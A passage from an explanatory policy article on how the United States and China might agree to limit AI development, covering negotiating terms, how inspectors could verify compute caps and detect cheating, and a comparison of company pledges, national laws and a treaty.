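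The United States and China also have to agree on terms, and they want different ones. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. If both countries accepted a cap at China's present level, the United States would have to switch off about eight ninths of its chips. If each cut its computing power by half, the United States would still have about nine times as much as China. Either arrangement might be safer than racing, but each government could still hold out for the one it prefers.

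The 2026 talks ran into a version of this problem. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected the September talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses", because Washington would not compromise on the issues China really cares about, access to technology and export controls. Export controls are awkward for negotiators because they are the main thing the United States could offer China, but Amodei and others rely on them to give a careful leader time. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, which would postpone the question of terms.

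### What inspectors would have to check

Governments can police a limit on training because the largest runs need so much equipment. Suppose a treaty banned runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, the level at which the Centre for Future Generations counts an open-weight model as powerful. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of its capacity, a run of that size takes about 29 million chip-days, or 290,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station supplies. That much equipment would be hard to hide at a single site.

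Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start from factory records and follow each chip to a data centre. But if a country has ten million such chips and inspectors lose track of just 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could finish the forbidden run in about 290 days. Inspectors would also have to know who is using each chip, because a developer can rent computing power abroad without moving any hardware, a problem the American restrictions of November 2026 had to address.

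They would also have to find data centres that nobody declared. Satellite images and electricity records work well for finding a 400-megawatt site, but less well if a cheater spreads the same chips over thirty sites of about 14 megawatts each, which look like ordinary business facilities. Splitting a training run between distant sites slows and complicates it, which might or might not deter a government.

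The hardest part is knowing what the chips inside a declared building are doing. A company could keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could rerun short stretches chosen at random to see whether they get the recorded result. If 2% of the recorded work is false, inspectors who check 100 stretches have an 87% chance of finding at least one false one, and checking 300 raises the chance above 99%. The method does not cover chips that are missing from the records, so it depends on the first two steps.

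It also works better for training than for automated research. The same chips can answer customers' questions or run thousands of automated researchers looking for better algorithms, and the two uses look much alike from outside. A rule like Gan's, which limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research, would require inspectors to tell them apart. Inspectors would need to see what the models are working on, and companies and governments will be reluctant to show that to a rival because an inspector who can read their research can also steal it.

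Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimated, after two years a developer could match the forbidden run with a ninth of the computing power, or about 32,000 chips for 100 days. A treaty would have to lower its limit every year, and eventually the limit would cover ordinary uses of AI.

When every company obeys the same rule, none of them gains on the others, but Gan points out that a company that cheats in secret still improves its odds, and more so when the rule is strict. In the model, speed rises with the square root of the computing power spent on research. A company that secretly goes from 0.06%, the share under the unlimited common rule, back to 50% would therefore move nearly 30 times as fast as its rivals. One month of cheating would produce more progress than two years under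 the rule, so inspectors would have to catch it within days or weeks.

Under the milder rule, which delays the end of the take-off by a year, companies may spend 7.7% on research. A cheater would move only about 2.5 times as fast as companies that comply, so inspectors could take months to catch it. But in the model, the milder rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% for the strict one. Stricter limits reduce the risk more but are harder to enforce, so negotiators who can arrange only slow inspections may have to settle for a weaker rule.

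### A pledge, a law and a treaty compared

| | Whom it binds | What it limits | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's pledge, such as Anthropic's until February | That company, until it changes its mind | Whatever the company chose to promise | Staff speak out, or the company admits it |
| The White House accord | Six companies, without penalties | Nothing about speed; it requires controls and audits | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees find it, but need not publish it |
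| A national law, such as the SAFE AI Act | Every developer in the country | Dangerous models and, if the regulator chooses, the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators see it from inside, and injured parties sue |
| A treaty between the United States and China | Both governments and, through their laws, their developers | Chips, training runs or research, as the parties agree | Inspectors visit declared sites, and satellites and spies look for the rest |

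A pledge is the quickest kind of agreement to make and the easiest to drop, but a conditional one may still be worth having. A company that promises to slow down if its main rivals do gives up nothing while they race, and it tells them that they would not be slowing down alone. Amodei's support for a global pause comes close to such a pledge, but the pause would have to include China, and no American competitor can meet that condition.

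A law can stop companies within a country from racing each other on speed, because none of them loses its place when all of them slow down. It applies to foreign developers only when they want to sell there. The usual objection is that China would catch up. How soon that would happen depends on the size of the American lead and on how much the law slows American companies. If Parrack's estimates are right, a modest limit could leave them ahead for years, but the objection is much stronger against a strict limit.

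Only a treaty could bind both countries, and it would need national laws to work, because governments would have to know what their own developers are doing before they could make promises about it. The evaluators and records that the SAFE AI Act calls for would help with this even if China never signed a treaty. The two governments could also test inspections at a single declared data centre on each side while a failure would do little harm. If they wait until one country is weeks from a decisive lead, that country will have the most to gain from refusing inspectors, and there will be no time to build what the inspectors need.
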